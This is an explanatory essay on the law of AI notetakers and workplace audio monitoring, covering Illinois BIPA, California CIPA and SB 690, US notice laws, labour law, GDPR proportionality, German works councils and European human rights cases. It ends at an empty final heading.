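Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to explain in writing why it wants a person's voiceprint and how long it will keep it, then get the person's written permission before collecting it. Staying on a call after an announcement doesn't count as permission, and a host can't sign for the guests. People can sue for $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeatedly collecting the same voiceprint in the same way has counted as a single violation, so a weekly meeting would not multiply the damages as it can in California.

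On 25 September 2026, Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom under BIPA in a federal court in California. According to *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026), they allege that Zoom's AI Companion tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices, and that these profiles are voiceprints. Guests without Zoom accounts allegedly saw only a pop-up saying that AI Companion was on. That notice might satisfy California's rule on recording, but it would fall well short of BIPA's requirements if the profiles count as voiceprints.

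The plaintiffs have tried to show this by experiment. They recorded a meeting with AI Companion and gave the audio to Scribe, a transcription tool that Zoom sells to developers. They included short, unlabelled voice samples that had been recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's speech throughout the meeting from the voice alone. The plaintiffs also cite a Zoom patent that describes storing voiceprints alongside user accounts.

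The experiment is good evidence that Zoom has software that can recognise a voice, but weaker evidence about what happened in the plaintiffs' meetings. It tested Scribe rather than AI Companion, and relies on Zoom's reported statement that the two share the same technology. Companies also patent many things they never build. Zoom could argue that it rarely needs to compare voices, except when several people share a microphone. The court will probably also have to decide whether a profile that exists only long enough to label one transcript is a voiceprint. If it is, many products that only separate "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" would need signed permission from every participant in Illinois who speaks.

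### Lawsuits over ordinary business tools

Business groups object that all-party consent laws mainly produce lawsuits over ordinary commercial software. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsors California's Senate Bill 690, counted about 600 suits against California businesses under the California Invasion of Privacy Act in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later, along with tens of thousands of letters demanding money. One solo lawyer targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The Alliance says that in 64 healthcare class actions, lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each.

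Most of those suits concern websites that pass visitors' internet addresses to advertising companies, not listening to speech. They rely on section 638.51, which covers devices that record the origin or destination of a communication but not its contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered that section the main source of abuse. It found that suits under sections 631 and 632 often involve serious intrusions, and cited a jury verdict under section 632 against Meta, which had obtained health details that women entered in the Flo period-tracking app.

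The first version of SB 690, which the state Senate passed 35 to 0 in 2025, exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping, eavesdropping and recording. Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* recounts that opponents asked whether a company could then record people secretly by changing a Zoom setting. The exemption went well beyond the website suits, which also worried the committee, and it would probably have ended most CIPA claims against companies like Otter and SoundHound.

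In the summer of 2026 the bill's author agreed to narrow it, and the governor signed the result on 30 September. Under the new law, only California's Attorney General may sue private companies under section 638.51 over websites and apps. This limit also applies to pending claims in suits filed within the two years before the law takes effect, which the committee expected to happen on 1 January 2027. Sections 631, 632 and 632.7 and the damages for violating them are unchanged, so the new law does not protect vendors of AI listeners from the suits they face.

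Business groups would prefer that the California Consumer Privacy Act govern commercial data instead. That law lets people opt out of the sale of their information, but it generally doesn't let them sue over how a company collected it, and it covers mainly large companies and data traders. Opting out also does little for someone who doesn't know an AI listener is on the call. Private suits matter because public enforcement has been rare. By the sponsor's own account, the Attorney General has never enforced CIPA over online activity.

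In a 2025 case about tracking on a clinic's website, Judge Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and suggested that the legislature start again. Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit wrote that California had failed to update section 631 since 1967 and that courts should not do so themselves. These criticisms apply less to AI listeners, at least on the question of consent, because a company that secretly receives a phone conversation is much closer to what legislators had in mind in 1967 than an advertising cookie is.

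The objection is strongest against the damages. It is hard to justify $260,000 for a year of planning meetings in which the consultant lost nothing, and sums like that encourage businesses to settle weak claims. But that is a reason to reduce the penalty and keep the duty, which is easy to meet because a business can usually comply by telling people, before they start talking, who is listening and why.

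## The view that employers may listen if they give notice

On this view, calls are part of the job, so an employer may check them as it checks any other work. It has to warn staff, but it doesn't need their permission. A company that runs a call centre, for example, supplies the phones, pays the staff and is responsible for what they promise customers. If an employee quotes the wrong price, leaks a client's details or bullies a colleague, the company may have to pay for it, and it can hardly step in if it never finds out.

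The argument is strongest for calls that staff make on the company's behalf, because the customer may also benefit if someone checks them. It is much weaker for two colleagues talking over lunch. Owning the phone or the room doesn't make the employer a party to every conversation there. The argument also doesn't apply to the customer, who never took a job with the company.

### The business-telephone exception

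The Wiretap Act has no general exception for employers, but it excludes some telephone equipment from its definition of an intercepting device. Under section 2510(5)(a)(i), a business that listens in on its own phone equipment does not intercept anything, as long as it uses the equipment in the ordinary course of its business. This exclusion covers businesses that use a phone service, while the adjacent one that protected RingCentral in *Lisota* covers the service's provider.

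Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by phone for L.M. Berry & Company. Berry told its staff that it monitored sales calls and would listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal. During a lunch break, a friend called Watkins at the office and asked about her interview with another firm. A supervisor was listening and told the manager that Watkins was interested in the other job.

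In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia rejected Berry's argument that it could listen to a personal call because it had a business interest in knowing whether its employee, Watkins, planned to leave. The court said the ordinary course of business "cannot be expanded to mean anything that interests a company". Berry could listen to a personal call to guard against misuse of the phone or to find out what kind of call it was, but then it had to stop listening. The court also found that Watkins had not consented. She had accepted a policy of monitoring sales calls, but knowing that Berry was able to listen to other calls did not mean she had agreed to it.

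Employers therefore rely heavily on written policies. If a policy says that the company records calls and an employee keeps using the phone, courts will usually infer consent, and under the federal one-party rule that consent covers the customer's side of the call too. In California, the customer would also have to agree. Because the inferred consent depends on the policy's wording, a company that warns its staff that it records everything has a better defence than one that promises them some privacy. Berry got into trouble partly because it had promised to leave personal calls alone.

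### Why a room is harder than a phone line

A microphone on a wall isn't telephone equipment, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it. Software that analyses calls on a vendor's servers may not qualify either. In *Sanders v. Robert Bosch Corp.* (1994), a company secretly recorded some of its phone lines around the clock because it feared bomb threats. The appeals court held that the recorder was not telephone equipment and that the threats did not justify recording everything. Another appeals court was more lenient in *Arias v. Mutual Central Alarm Service* (2000), where an alarm company also recorded its lines around the clock. An alarm company may need to prove exactly what someone said during an emergency, and most offices have no comparable reason to keep a microphone on.

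The rule in *Watkins* is also hard to apply to conversations in a room. A phone call has a beginning, an end and usually one main subject, and an employer can give staff a separate line for personal calls. In a room, people go from the quarterly figures to someone's hospital appointment and back within a minute. Software could try to detect and delete the personal part, but it would have to process that part first.

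That leaves consent by notice, which still doesn't cover visitors who talk among themselves without having seen a sign.

Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) reports that Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, is connected to staff headsets in US restaurants and can detect whether employees say "please" and "thank you" to customers. The company was testing the headset in 500 restaurants and says it aims to coach employees, not score them on particular phrases. Taking an order is plainly business, but if the microphone stays open between orders, it could pick up employees talking to each other and raise the same problems as a microphone on the wall.

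### Four state notice laws

Giving notice helps employers under federal law, but four north-eastern states require it. In *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, Gilligan, Silver and colleagues compare the four laws, which differ quite a lot.

| State | What the law covers | Notice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Phone calls, email and internet use, for private employers | Written notice on hiring, which the employee must acknowledge, and a posted notice | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for the third and later offences |
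| Connecticut | Employees' activities and communications, by most electronic means | Written notice in advance and a workplace poster; since October 2026, also the specific location of the monitoring | The same as New York |
| Delaware | Phone calls, email and internet use | One written notice, which the employee must acknowledge, or an electronic notice on each day of use | $100 per violation |
| Maine | Monitoring through any electronic device or system, apart from security cameras and devices on company vehicles | Notice in job interviews, before monitoring starts, and in writing every year | $100 to $500 per violation |

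New York and Delaware wrote their laws for office phones and computers. These laws probably cover a notetaker on a video call, because the call runs over the internet, but probably not a microphone that picks up speech in a room. Connecticut's and Maine's definitions are broad enough to include such a microphone. Maine exempts security cameras, so a company might argue that a camera with a microphone is also exempt, but the text mentions only cameras.

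A separate law in the Connecticut General Statutes, *Use of electronic surveillance devices by employers limited* (2023), bars employers from recording or monitoring staff, even with notice, in areas meant for their health or comfort, such as restrooms, locker rooms and lounges. The ban explicitly includes sound. The law also prohibits recording negotiations over an employment contract unless everyone agrees. An AI notetaker that joins every meeting on a manager's calendar could easily break this second rule by accident.

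The fines for failing to give notice are small. Verrill's *What Maine’s New Employer Surveillance Law Means for Maine Employers* (2026) notes that Maine's law doesn't settle whether a violation means one employee, one monitoring tool or one incident. Depending on the reading, the maximum fine for a company with 200 employees could be $500 or $100,000. Maine's employees can't sue over a missing notice, and New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Most employers face a bigger risk under the federal Wiretap Act. An employer that never told its staff about the recording has no policy from which a court could infer consent, which exposes it to the Act's much larger awards.

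Complying with a state law doesn't guarantee that defence either. New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) sets out a notice telling employees that their calls, emails and internet use "may be subject to monitoring at any and all times". That is close to telling them that the employer is able to listen, which was not enough in *Watkins*. The signed acknowledgement and the words "any and all" make the New York notice stronger than what Berry had, but a careful employer would also say that it does record, and how.

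Maine's LD 61 has an effective date of 29 July 2026, although Verrill gives 14 July, as does Preti's *Maine Employers are Subject to Heightened Compliance Scrutiny* (2026). Legislators passed the bill in June 2025, and it became law without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026. Ordinary laws in Maine take effect 90 days after the session ends, so 14 July would fit a session that ended in mid-April. But the Maine Legislature records that it adjourned on 29 April, with a general effective date of 29 July, and Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) lists LD 61 under that date.

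### Homes and personal phones in Maine

Maine's is the only one of the four notice laws that also limits monitoring at home. An employer may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or personal vehicle, or on their property, unless the job requires it. Vorys' *Workplace Electronic Monitoring Becomes a “Maine” Issue for Employers* reads "audiovisual" as including sound alone. If that is right, a company can't keep a microphone open on a home worker's laptop all day just to check what they are doing.

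The exception for job duties could remove much of this protection, because employers write the job descriptions. Gilligan and colleagues expect that companies will still be able to require staff to turn on their cameras for work calls from home. Recording a call-centre employee's customer calls would probably be allowed too. Keeping the microphone on between calls would be harder to defend, since it would pick up the employee's family at home, who have no job duties and get no notice.

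Employees in Maine can also refuse to install data-collection apps on their own devices if the purpose is surveillance. That should cover call-recording apps on personal phones. According to the Maine Department of Labor's poster *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), employers cannot dismiss or penalise people who use this right. Gilligan and colleagues still doubt that refusing is free of consequences, because a company might exclude the employee from a scheme for using personal phones at work. The company could also issue its own phones, which Verrill recommends where it needs the monitoring.

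### When staff talk about organising

Notice has a different effect in labour law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to organise and to act together over pay and conditions, even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, lets managers watch open union activity if they do nothing out of the ordinary. Managers may not spy on union activity or give employees the impression that they are doing so, so a warning that would help an employer under the Wiretap Act could count against the employer under the National Labor Relations Act.

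Suppose four warehouse workers discuss asking for a raise in a room with a permanent monitor, and their manager reads in the monitor's daily summary that "pay complaints" came up. The manager didn't set out to spy on anyone. If the company had installed the monitor years earlier to detect accidents, it could say that nothing unusual had happened. Its position would be much weaker if it had installed the monitor a week after hearing about a union drive, or had set the software to look for such discussions. Where staff already have a union, the company may also have to bargain before installing a monitor, as the Board held about hidden cameras at Colgate-Palmolive in 1997.

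In October 2022 the Board's General Counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a stricter approach in memo GC 23-02. She wanted the Board to presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could rebut this by showing that it had a legitimate need and that its system was narrow. Even then, it would normally have to tell staff what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

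William Cowen, then the acting General Counsel, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The memo had never bound the Board, so the older rules on spying still apply. But the General Counsel decides which complaints go forward, and employees generally can't take a section 7 claim to court themselves. The withdrawal therefore made it less likely that anyone would test Abruzzo's theory in a case about an AI listener.

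Section 7 also protects employees who jointly object to the monitoring. Tech Times UK reports that in June 2026 Meta paused software that tracked keystrokes and screen activity, after more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. None of the four notice laws gives staff a way to stop monitoring at work.

### Fifty criteria at Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, part of a British grocery and funerals group, advises people on wills, probate and estates. In the summer of 2026 it began using a system built on an OpenAI model to record and score every call between its staff and customers. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), citing *The Guardian*'s original story, reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass or fail scores, which they use to analyse performance. The system covers dozens of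 employees, and many of their callers have recently lost a relative.

The company's defence is close to the general case for employers. The company says that AI lets it review all its calls, which helps it coach staff and meet its obligations to the solicitors' regulator, and that people still make the decisions. It also told Rose that it had received no formal complaints or grievances, and that staff had not criticised the system in a recent survey.

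An employee told *The Guardian* anonymously that the system was dystopian and that, unlike someone occasionally listening in to check compliance, it covers every word. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said, "Unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers", as quoted in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). The union told a government consultation that monitoring damages trust and health and costs employers money through sickness and resignations, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026).

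The two sides mostly agree about what the system does. The lack of grievances isn't very reassuring after only a couple of months, particularly since a critic wanted to stay anonymous. The company's point that the AI makes no decisions is fair, but a manager who sees a run of failed calls will probably act on it. *The Guardian* also reported that the company uses the data partly to increase sales, which has little to do with satisfying the regulator or treating the bereaved kindly.

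British data protection law requires more than notice from employers. Under New York's statute, however, a company could introduce the same system without telling staff anything new. The notice they signed when they joined would already cover monitoring "by any lawful means", and it wouldn't have to mention AI, scores or any of the 50 criteria.

### People who need the job

The main objection to this view is that notice gives a choice only to people who can afford to leave. A Co-op employee who dislikes the scoring can resign, but that is little help to someone who has rent to pay. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps employees organise, who argues that companies tend to test the more intrusive tools on the workers with the least power.

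Applicants can usually see what a job's shifts are, but they may not be able to see how they will be monitored. This weakens the argument that monitoring is like shifts, uniforms and other working conditions that people accept without choosing. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) found that 81.3 per cent of the people they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres faced constant voice recording. Workers described scores that dropped without explanation and criteria they couldn't see, and employers often consulted staff representatives only after deciding to buy the system. According to union representatives, scores for the emotional tone of calls can change variable pay by up to 40 per cent. An employee learns almost nothing about such a system from a notice that mentions only "monitoring".

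Better notices would help a little. Maine's rule about interviews is the most useful existing notice rule because people learn about the surveillance before they have turned down other offers, although the employer only has to say that it uses surveillance. Requiring companies to disclose the purpose and the scoring criteria would let staff challenge mistakes, but it still wouldn't let them refuse the surveillance.

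Employers reply that a right to refuse would protect the wrong people, since an employee who is cheating customers would be the first to use it. Even a warning can ruin an investigation, because a manager who harasses junior staff in private meetings will behave well when a notetaker is visible. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-73* (2026) makes an exception for such cases. It lets an employer monitor without prior notice if the employer has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating the legal rights of the company or its staff, or creating a hostile workplace, and if monitoring may produce evidence of the misconduct.

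This reply is convincing when an employer has a particular suspicion, but Connecticut's exception removes only the duty to give notice under state law. The Wiretap Act still applies. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), the owners of an Arkansas liquor store suspected that an employee, Sibbie Deal, had been involved in a burglary there, and secretly recorded about 22 hours of calls on the store's phone. They heard nothing that linked her to the burglary, but they learned about an affair and fired her for selling a keg of beer at cost. The owners had told her that they might monitor calls to reduce personal use. The appeals court held that this was not consent and upheld an award of $40,000 to Deal and the man she had been talking to.

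An employer that runs a permanent monitor in case something turns up can't point to the reasonable grounds that Connecticut requires for secret monitoring, because the monitor starts recording before the employer suspects anyone.

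## The view that listening must be necessary and proportionate

European data protection authorities give little weight to agreement from people who can't refuse. When an employee clicks "accept" as the boss starts a transcript, you can't tell from the click whether they are happy to be recorded or just don't want to be the only one who objects. So the authorities ask employers to show that they need to listen for a definite purpose and that the harm to the people recorded doesn't outweigh that need.

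This approach protects people who never get a chance to agree, such as a customer whom colleagues discuss in a meeting. It also means a team can't keep a permanent transcript of its office just because everyone consents, since the GDPR still limits how much data a company collects and how long it keeps the data. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so someone who records a family dinner as a keepsake doesn't have to justify the recording under it.

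### Choosing a purpose and a legal basis

The controller, usually the company whose employee switches on the notetaker, first identifies its purpose for listening. *AI voice transcription*, published in January 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats transcribing a meeting and training a model on the recorded voices as separate operations, each with its own purpose and legal basis. The AEPD notes that training often involves people listening to the recordings and transcribing them by hand, so the company must tell participants about that too.

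Companies with a notetaker usually consider three of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: contract, consent and legitimate interests. A contract rarely works as a basis. GDD's *Gesprächstranskription* (2026), a short guide from a German data protection association, accepts it only if the company cannot perform the contract without a transcript, and most conversations can go ahead without one. A legal duty, another of the six, usually doesn't help either, since even the German rules that make financial firms record some calls don't require them to transcribe the calls.

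Consent must be free, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on it where one side has much more power than the other. BayLDA, the Bavarian authority that supervises private companies, reports that consent has often proved impractical at work because it is doubtful whether employees give it freely. According to ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Ares Capital €200,000 for making its drivers install, on their own phones, apps that tracked their location, communications, contacts and health data. The company could not rely on the drivers' consent, which the AEPD considered not freely given, or on their employment contracts.

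Consent is also impractical for meetings, because if one of eight participants withdraws it halfway through, the company has to stop transcribing that person and may have to stop altogether. A client or an outside consultant can refuse more easily than an employee, so a template that GDD (2026) published in June uses consent as the legal basis for outsiders and legitimate interests for staff.

### The legitimate-interests test

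A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not override it. BayLDA (2024), summarising guidelines from the board of EU data protection authorities, stresses that this basis is neither a last resort nor automatically available.

The first condition is easy to meet, because wanting an accurate record of a meeting is legitimate. The disagreement is mostly about necessity. A company may not transcribe if something less intrusive would work equally well. According to GDD's January guide, transcription isn't necessary if someone could simply take minutes. The law firm SKW Schwarz disagrees in *Transcription of Video Conferences* (2026), because manual minutes are less complete and take more work. BayLDA expects companies to consider minutes or handwritten notes first,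 but accepts that these may not work as well for long and complex meetings, for international teams, or for people who need the text in order to take part.

Whether listening counts as necessary depends largely on how the company describes its purpose. Minutes are enough if it wants to know what the team decided, but a company that wants a complete record of everything people said needs a recording or transcript, so it will almost always pass the necessity test. The third condition has to exclude such cases, because a company has little need for every word of a routine status update.

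SKW Schwarz thinks that ordinary project meetings can pass the balancing test if the company uses the transcript only as a record, tells people beforehand, doesn't profile them, and gives them a real way to opt out. The firm rules out disciplinary hearings, job interviews and individual meetings with HR, where people have more to lose. Participants can also object during the meeting, and BayLDA then requires the company to stop processing their words and, where appropriate, to remove or anonymise those already in the transcript.

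### Sensitive information

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, religion and union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. A voice is biometric, but BayLDA doesn't normally treat voice data used for transcription as a special category, because the software only needs to separate speakers, not identify them. It separates them using numerical profiles of their voices and clues such as which account or microphone is active. The plaintiffs suing Zoom under Illinois's biometric privacy law argue that similar profiles are voiceprints, so the same feature could need signed permission in Illinois but no special justification in Bavaria.

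The content of a conversation can be sensitive even if the speakers' voices aren't. For example, someone explaining a missed deadline may mention chemotherapy. BayLDA expects the company to remove such passages promptly and not use them, so in practice a person or another program has to check the transcript.

### Telling people throughout

The GDPR requires the controller to tell people who is collecting their data, why, for how long and who will receive it. Zoom and its competitors show a pop-up, but SKW Schwarz thinks these pop-ups generally don't contain enough information. GDD recommends putting the information in the invitation, so people have time to object before they are in front of their colleagues.

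Spain's authority, the AEPD, went further in *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, which the law firm blog Inside Privacy dates to 20 April 2026. The paper recommends a signal that lasts for the whole recording, such as an on-screen notice, a light or a periodic tone. It treats consent as specific to one session, so people must agree again each time. The controller must also make sure that recording stops automatically when the session ends. Granola's notetaker would have trouble meeting this requirement because it may keep transcribing if people hang up and carry on talking.

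The AEPD also cites its own decision PS/00342/2023, in which it refused to treat joining a session as consent, even though the organiser had warned people that joining would count. The AEPD's *Resolución de recurso de reposición* covers a separate case, in which the authority fined the organiser of an online course €10,000 for using a participant's recorded testimonial in advertising. The organiser's appeal relied on Zoom's standard notice that anyone who stays in the meeting consents to being recorded. Even if staying counted as consent, it would cover the recording but not the advertisement.

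In its June 2026 guide to transcribing council meetings, the data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026) adapts these duties to in-person meetings. It suggests a spoken announcement or a light to signal recording, and requires the minutes to state which parts the council recorded. The guide treats councillors as speaking in their capacity as holders of public office, but lets the council transcribe its staff only as far as their official tasks require.

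### Assessment, deletion and correction

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the system, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and what the controller will do about them. This can expose a weak proposal, as it did when lawyers for the Swedish city of Helsingborg reviewed a transcription tool called Klang AI. They accepted that efficiency can count towards necessity, but the proposal didn't explain which shortcomings the tool would fix or what gains the city expected (Helsingborgs stad, 2025).

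Because a company may keep data only as long as it needs them, GDD advises deleting the audio when the transcript is finished, unless there is another legitimate reason to keep it. BayLDA prefers live captions that nobody stores, which help a deaf colleague follow the meeting and leave no record that could leak. Without the audio, however, people can't easily prove that a transcript is wrong.

Transcription errors matter because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a transcript attributes words to a named person. The AEPD gives the example of software that transcribes "Schindler" as "Hitler". The company must correct such mistakes without undue delay. Because it knows that transcription software makes mistakes, it must also look for them. People can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the company must normally provide it within a month. The AEPD doesn't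 accept the presence of other speakers as a blanket reason to refuse, because the company can mask their data.

### Where the authorities differ

German data protection authorities disagree about whether legitimate interests can justify recording or transcribing conversations. Those in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg accept this basis for transcripts in suitable cases. According to SKW Schwarz, Saxony's authority generally rejects it for recorded calls, because it doubts that recording is necessary and gives more weight to confidentiality. Companies using similar software could therefore get different answers depending on which state they are in.

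Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has been more open to transcription, in a much more sensitive setting. The municipality of Kalmar wants to record and transcribe conversations between social workers and the people they help, and have a language model draft a summary. IMY's *Transkribering inom socialtjänsten* (2026) found much to suggest that this would be necessary and proportionate. Social workers must by law document these conversations, so Kalmar can rely on its legal duties and its public task instead of consent or legitimate interests.

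That explains the legal basis, but a parent under investigation is hardly freer to refuse than an employee is. Parents therefore need some other protection, and IMY relies heavily on social workers checking each summary, though it warns that they may trust the software too much or lack the time to check. Kalmar kommun's *Konsekvensbedömning enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, the municipality's impact assessment, gives the shortage of time as a reason for buying the tool. If social workers are as short of time as the assessment suggests, some will probably approve summaries without reading them closely.

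The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, is the most explicit about always-on microphones. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* advises employers to keep audio recording off by default and use it only in exceptional circumstances. One example is a taxi camera that records sound only if, say, a passenger becomes threatening. The ICO considers continuous audio or video monitoring of workers rarely justifiable.

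The ICO also advises that recording the content of every call is not usually proportionate, although employers may monitor business calls for training or quality control. Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every call, so it would need to explain why checking a sample isn't enough, and its duties to the solicitors' regulator might not be a sufficient reason. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection*.

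### Works councils in Germany

German employees can also influence the decision through their works council before the software is introduced. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council the right to agree to or refuse technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A notetaker that records who said what and when almost certainly qualifies.

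If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the council can't block a system forever. But if the employer goes ahead without an agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to argue that it needs one.

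The resulting works agreement might limit transcription to certain meetings, ban its use in appraisals and set a date for deletion. GDD considers that such an agreement can also serve as the legal basis under the GDPR. But the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024, in a case about staff data in Workday's software, that works agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including necessity, and that courts can check whether they do.

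This is much stronger than a right to notice, because the employer has to negotiate. But only workplaces with at least five eligible employees can elect a council, and most small firms don't have one. The council also doesn't represent the customer on the other end of the call.

### The human rights court in Strasbourg

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then showed him 45 pages of them, including messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him for breaking its ban on using company equipment for personal purposes.

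In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee's private life and correspondence when they upheld his dismissal for sending personal messages at work. The court said that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The company had banned personal messages, but this was not enough, because the Romanian courts had not established whether it had told him in advance that it might read them.

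Under the judgment, national courts should examine whether the employer gave clear notice before monitoring began, how much it monitored and for how long, and how many people saw the results. An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of messages than to log that someone sent them. Courts should also consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and what safeguards there were, especially against reading content without prior notice. These factors concern messages but apply at least as naturally to speech. A system that transcribes everything would do badly on most of them even if every employee had received notice.

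Notice is one factor among several, so surveillance without it isn't always unlawful. In 2009 the manager of a Spanish supermarket noticed stock losses that reached almost €25,000 in one month. The company installed visible cameras at the exits and hidden ones aimed at the tills. After ten days it had footage of employees helping customers and each other to steal, and it dismissed 14 people. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) the court found by 14 votes to 3 that the employees' right to privacy had not been violated.

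The court said that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify hidden cameras, but the company had reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and large losses. The tills were open to the public, few people watched the footage, and the company stopped filming once it had identified the culprits. UK guidance is similar. Professional Security's *ICO on workplace monitoring* reports that employers may be able to justify covert monitoring to detect suspected crime or gross misconduct, after an impact assessment.

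A hidden microphone would be harder to defend than those cameras, because it records whatever people say, not just what they do at the till. Using one would normally also be a crime in Germany. In a country whose criminal law allows it, an employer with a specific suspicion could still argue for a short recording, but *López Ribalda* does not support recording people first and looking for grounds for suspicion afterwards.

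### A project meeting and an office microphone

Suppose a software company in Munich has 40 employees in one open-plan office. Eight of them hold a weekly 45-minute project meeting by video, and the company wants to transcribe it so that absent colleagues can catch up. The company also wants a ceiling microphone that transcribes office conversations all day, to search for useful ideas and spot problems early.

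Transcribing the meeting can probably pass the test of necessity and proportionality. Its purpose is specific, and a transcript may well serve absent colleagues better than minutes, particularly if the discussion is technical. The people present expect to talk about work and can see that the software is running. The company could announce the transcription in the invitation, turn off sentiment analysis, stop the vendor from training on the data, and delete the audio at once and the transcript when the project ends. Heuking's *Legally Compliant Use of AI Transcription Tools in Businesses* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends letting objectors use another channel, so someone might send comments in writing. The works council would still have to agree.

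The microphone fails the test much earlier. "Useful ideas and early problems" is barely a purpose, because almost anything people say could fit it. A suggestion box, a weekly meeting or an occasional question would achieve most of it with far less intrusion. Over a 40-hour week the microphone would capture about 53 times as many hours as the meeting, from five times as many people, and it would pick up their phone calls home. BayLDA has advised that blanket or permanent transcription is not normally justified even in video meetings.

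Consent would not make the listening lawful. The forty employees are unlikely to all agree freely, and on the Spanish view consent lasts for only one session. An open office has no natural sessions, so each working day would have to count as one, and staff would have to agree again every morning.

The right to object is harder to honour in an open office than on a video call, where the software can drop the objector's audio stream. In an open office, the only way to leave out one employee's words automatically is to recognise that employee's voice. This would mean building a voiceprint to identify the person, which brings the data under Article 9. The company would then have to collect more sensitive data about people who object than about those who don't.

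Access requests would also be expensive to answer. If the company kept transcripts for 13 weeks, it would hold 520 hours of talk. An employee who asked for a copy would be entitled to their own words from all of it, with colleagues' private remarks masked. The same request about the project meeting would cover less than ten hours.

The company could instead use a microphone that listens only for breaking glass outside office hours, processes the sound on the device and stores nothing unless it detects a break. This would have a clear purpose and record very little speech. It would still need an assessment and notice, but it would have a reasonable chance of being considered necessary and proportionate.

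### Cost, vagueness and uneven enforcement

Businesses object that these requirements are expensive to meet. A firm of ten people could easily spend longer on the paperwork for a notetaker than the notetaker saves in a month. But much of that work is needed only once. GDD's June template includes a works agreement, a company policy and a code of conduct, and one assessment can cover all of a company's ordinary project meetings. The recurring work, such as checking transcripts and answering access requests, grows with the amount a company records, which gives companies a good reason to record less.

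The complaint about vagueness is fairer. "Necessary" evidently means different things in Munich and Leipzig, and experts disagree about whether minutes are an adequate substitute for a transcript. In Germany, a company that gets the balancing test wrong risks more than a fine. SKW Schwarz reads a Federal Constitutional Court decision of July 2025 as meaning that a valid basis under data protection law also makes a recording lawful under criminal law, so the company might lose that defence. But the uncertainty mostly concerns ordinary meetings, and none of these authorities endorses transcribing an office's conversations all day.

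The hardest objection to answer is that enforcement is uneven. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the two Spanish fines discussed here were €10,000 and €200,000. A person who sues for compensation under the GDPR must show actual harm, whereas a Californian can claim $5,000 without having lost anything. Bărbulescu won ten years after his dismissal, and the Strasbourg court awarded him only his costs.

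An employer may even benefit from breaking the rules. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that a company could generally use footage from visible cameras to prove an employee's deliberate misconduct, even if the filming had breached data protection law. An employer may therefore decide that the evidence is worth a small risk of a fine. Works councils partly offset this because they act before recording starts, but where there is no council, much depends on whether an employee will complain about the boss.

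### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

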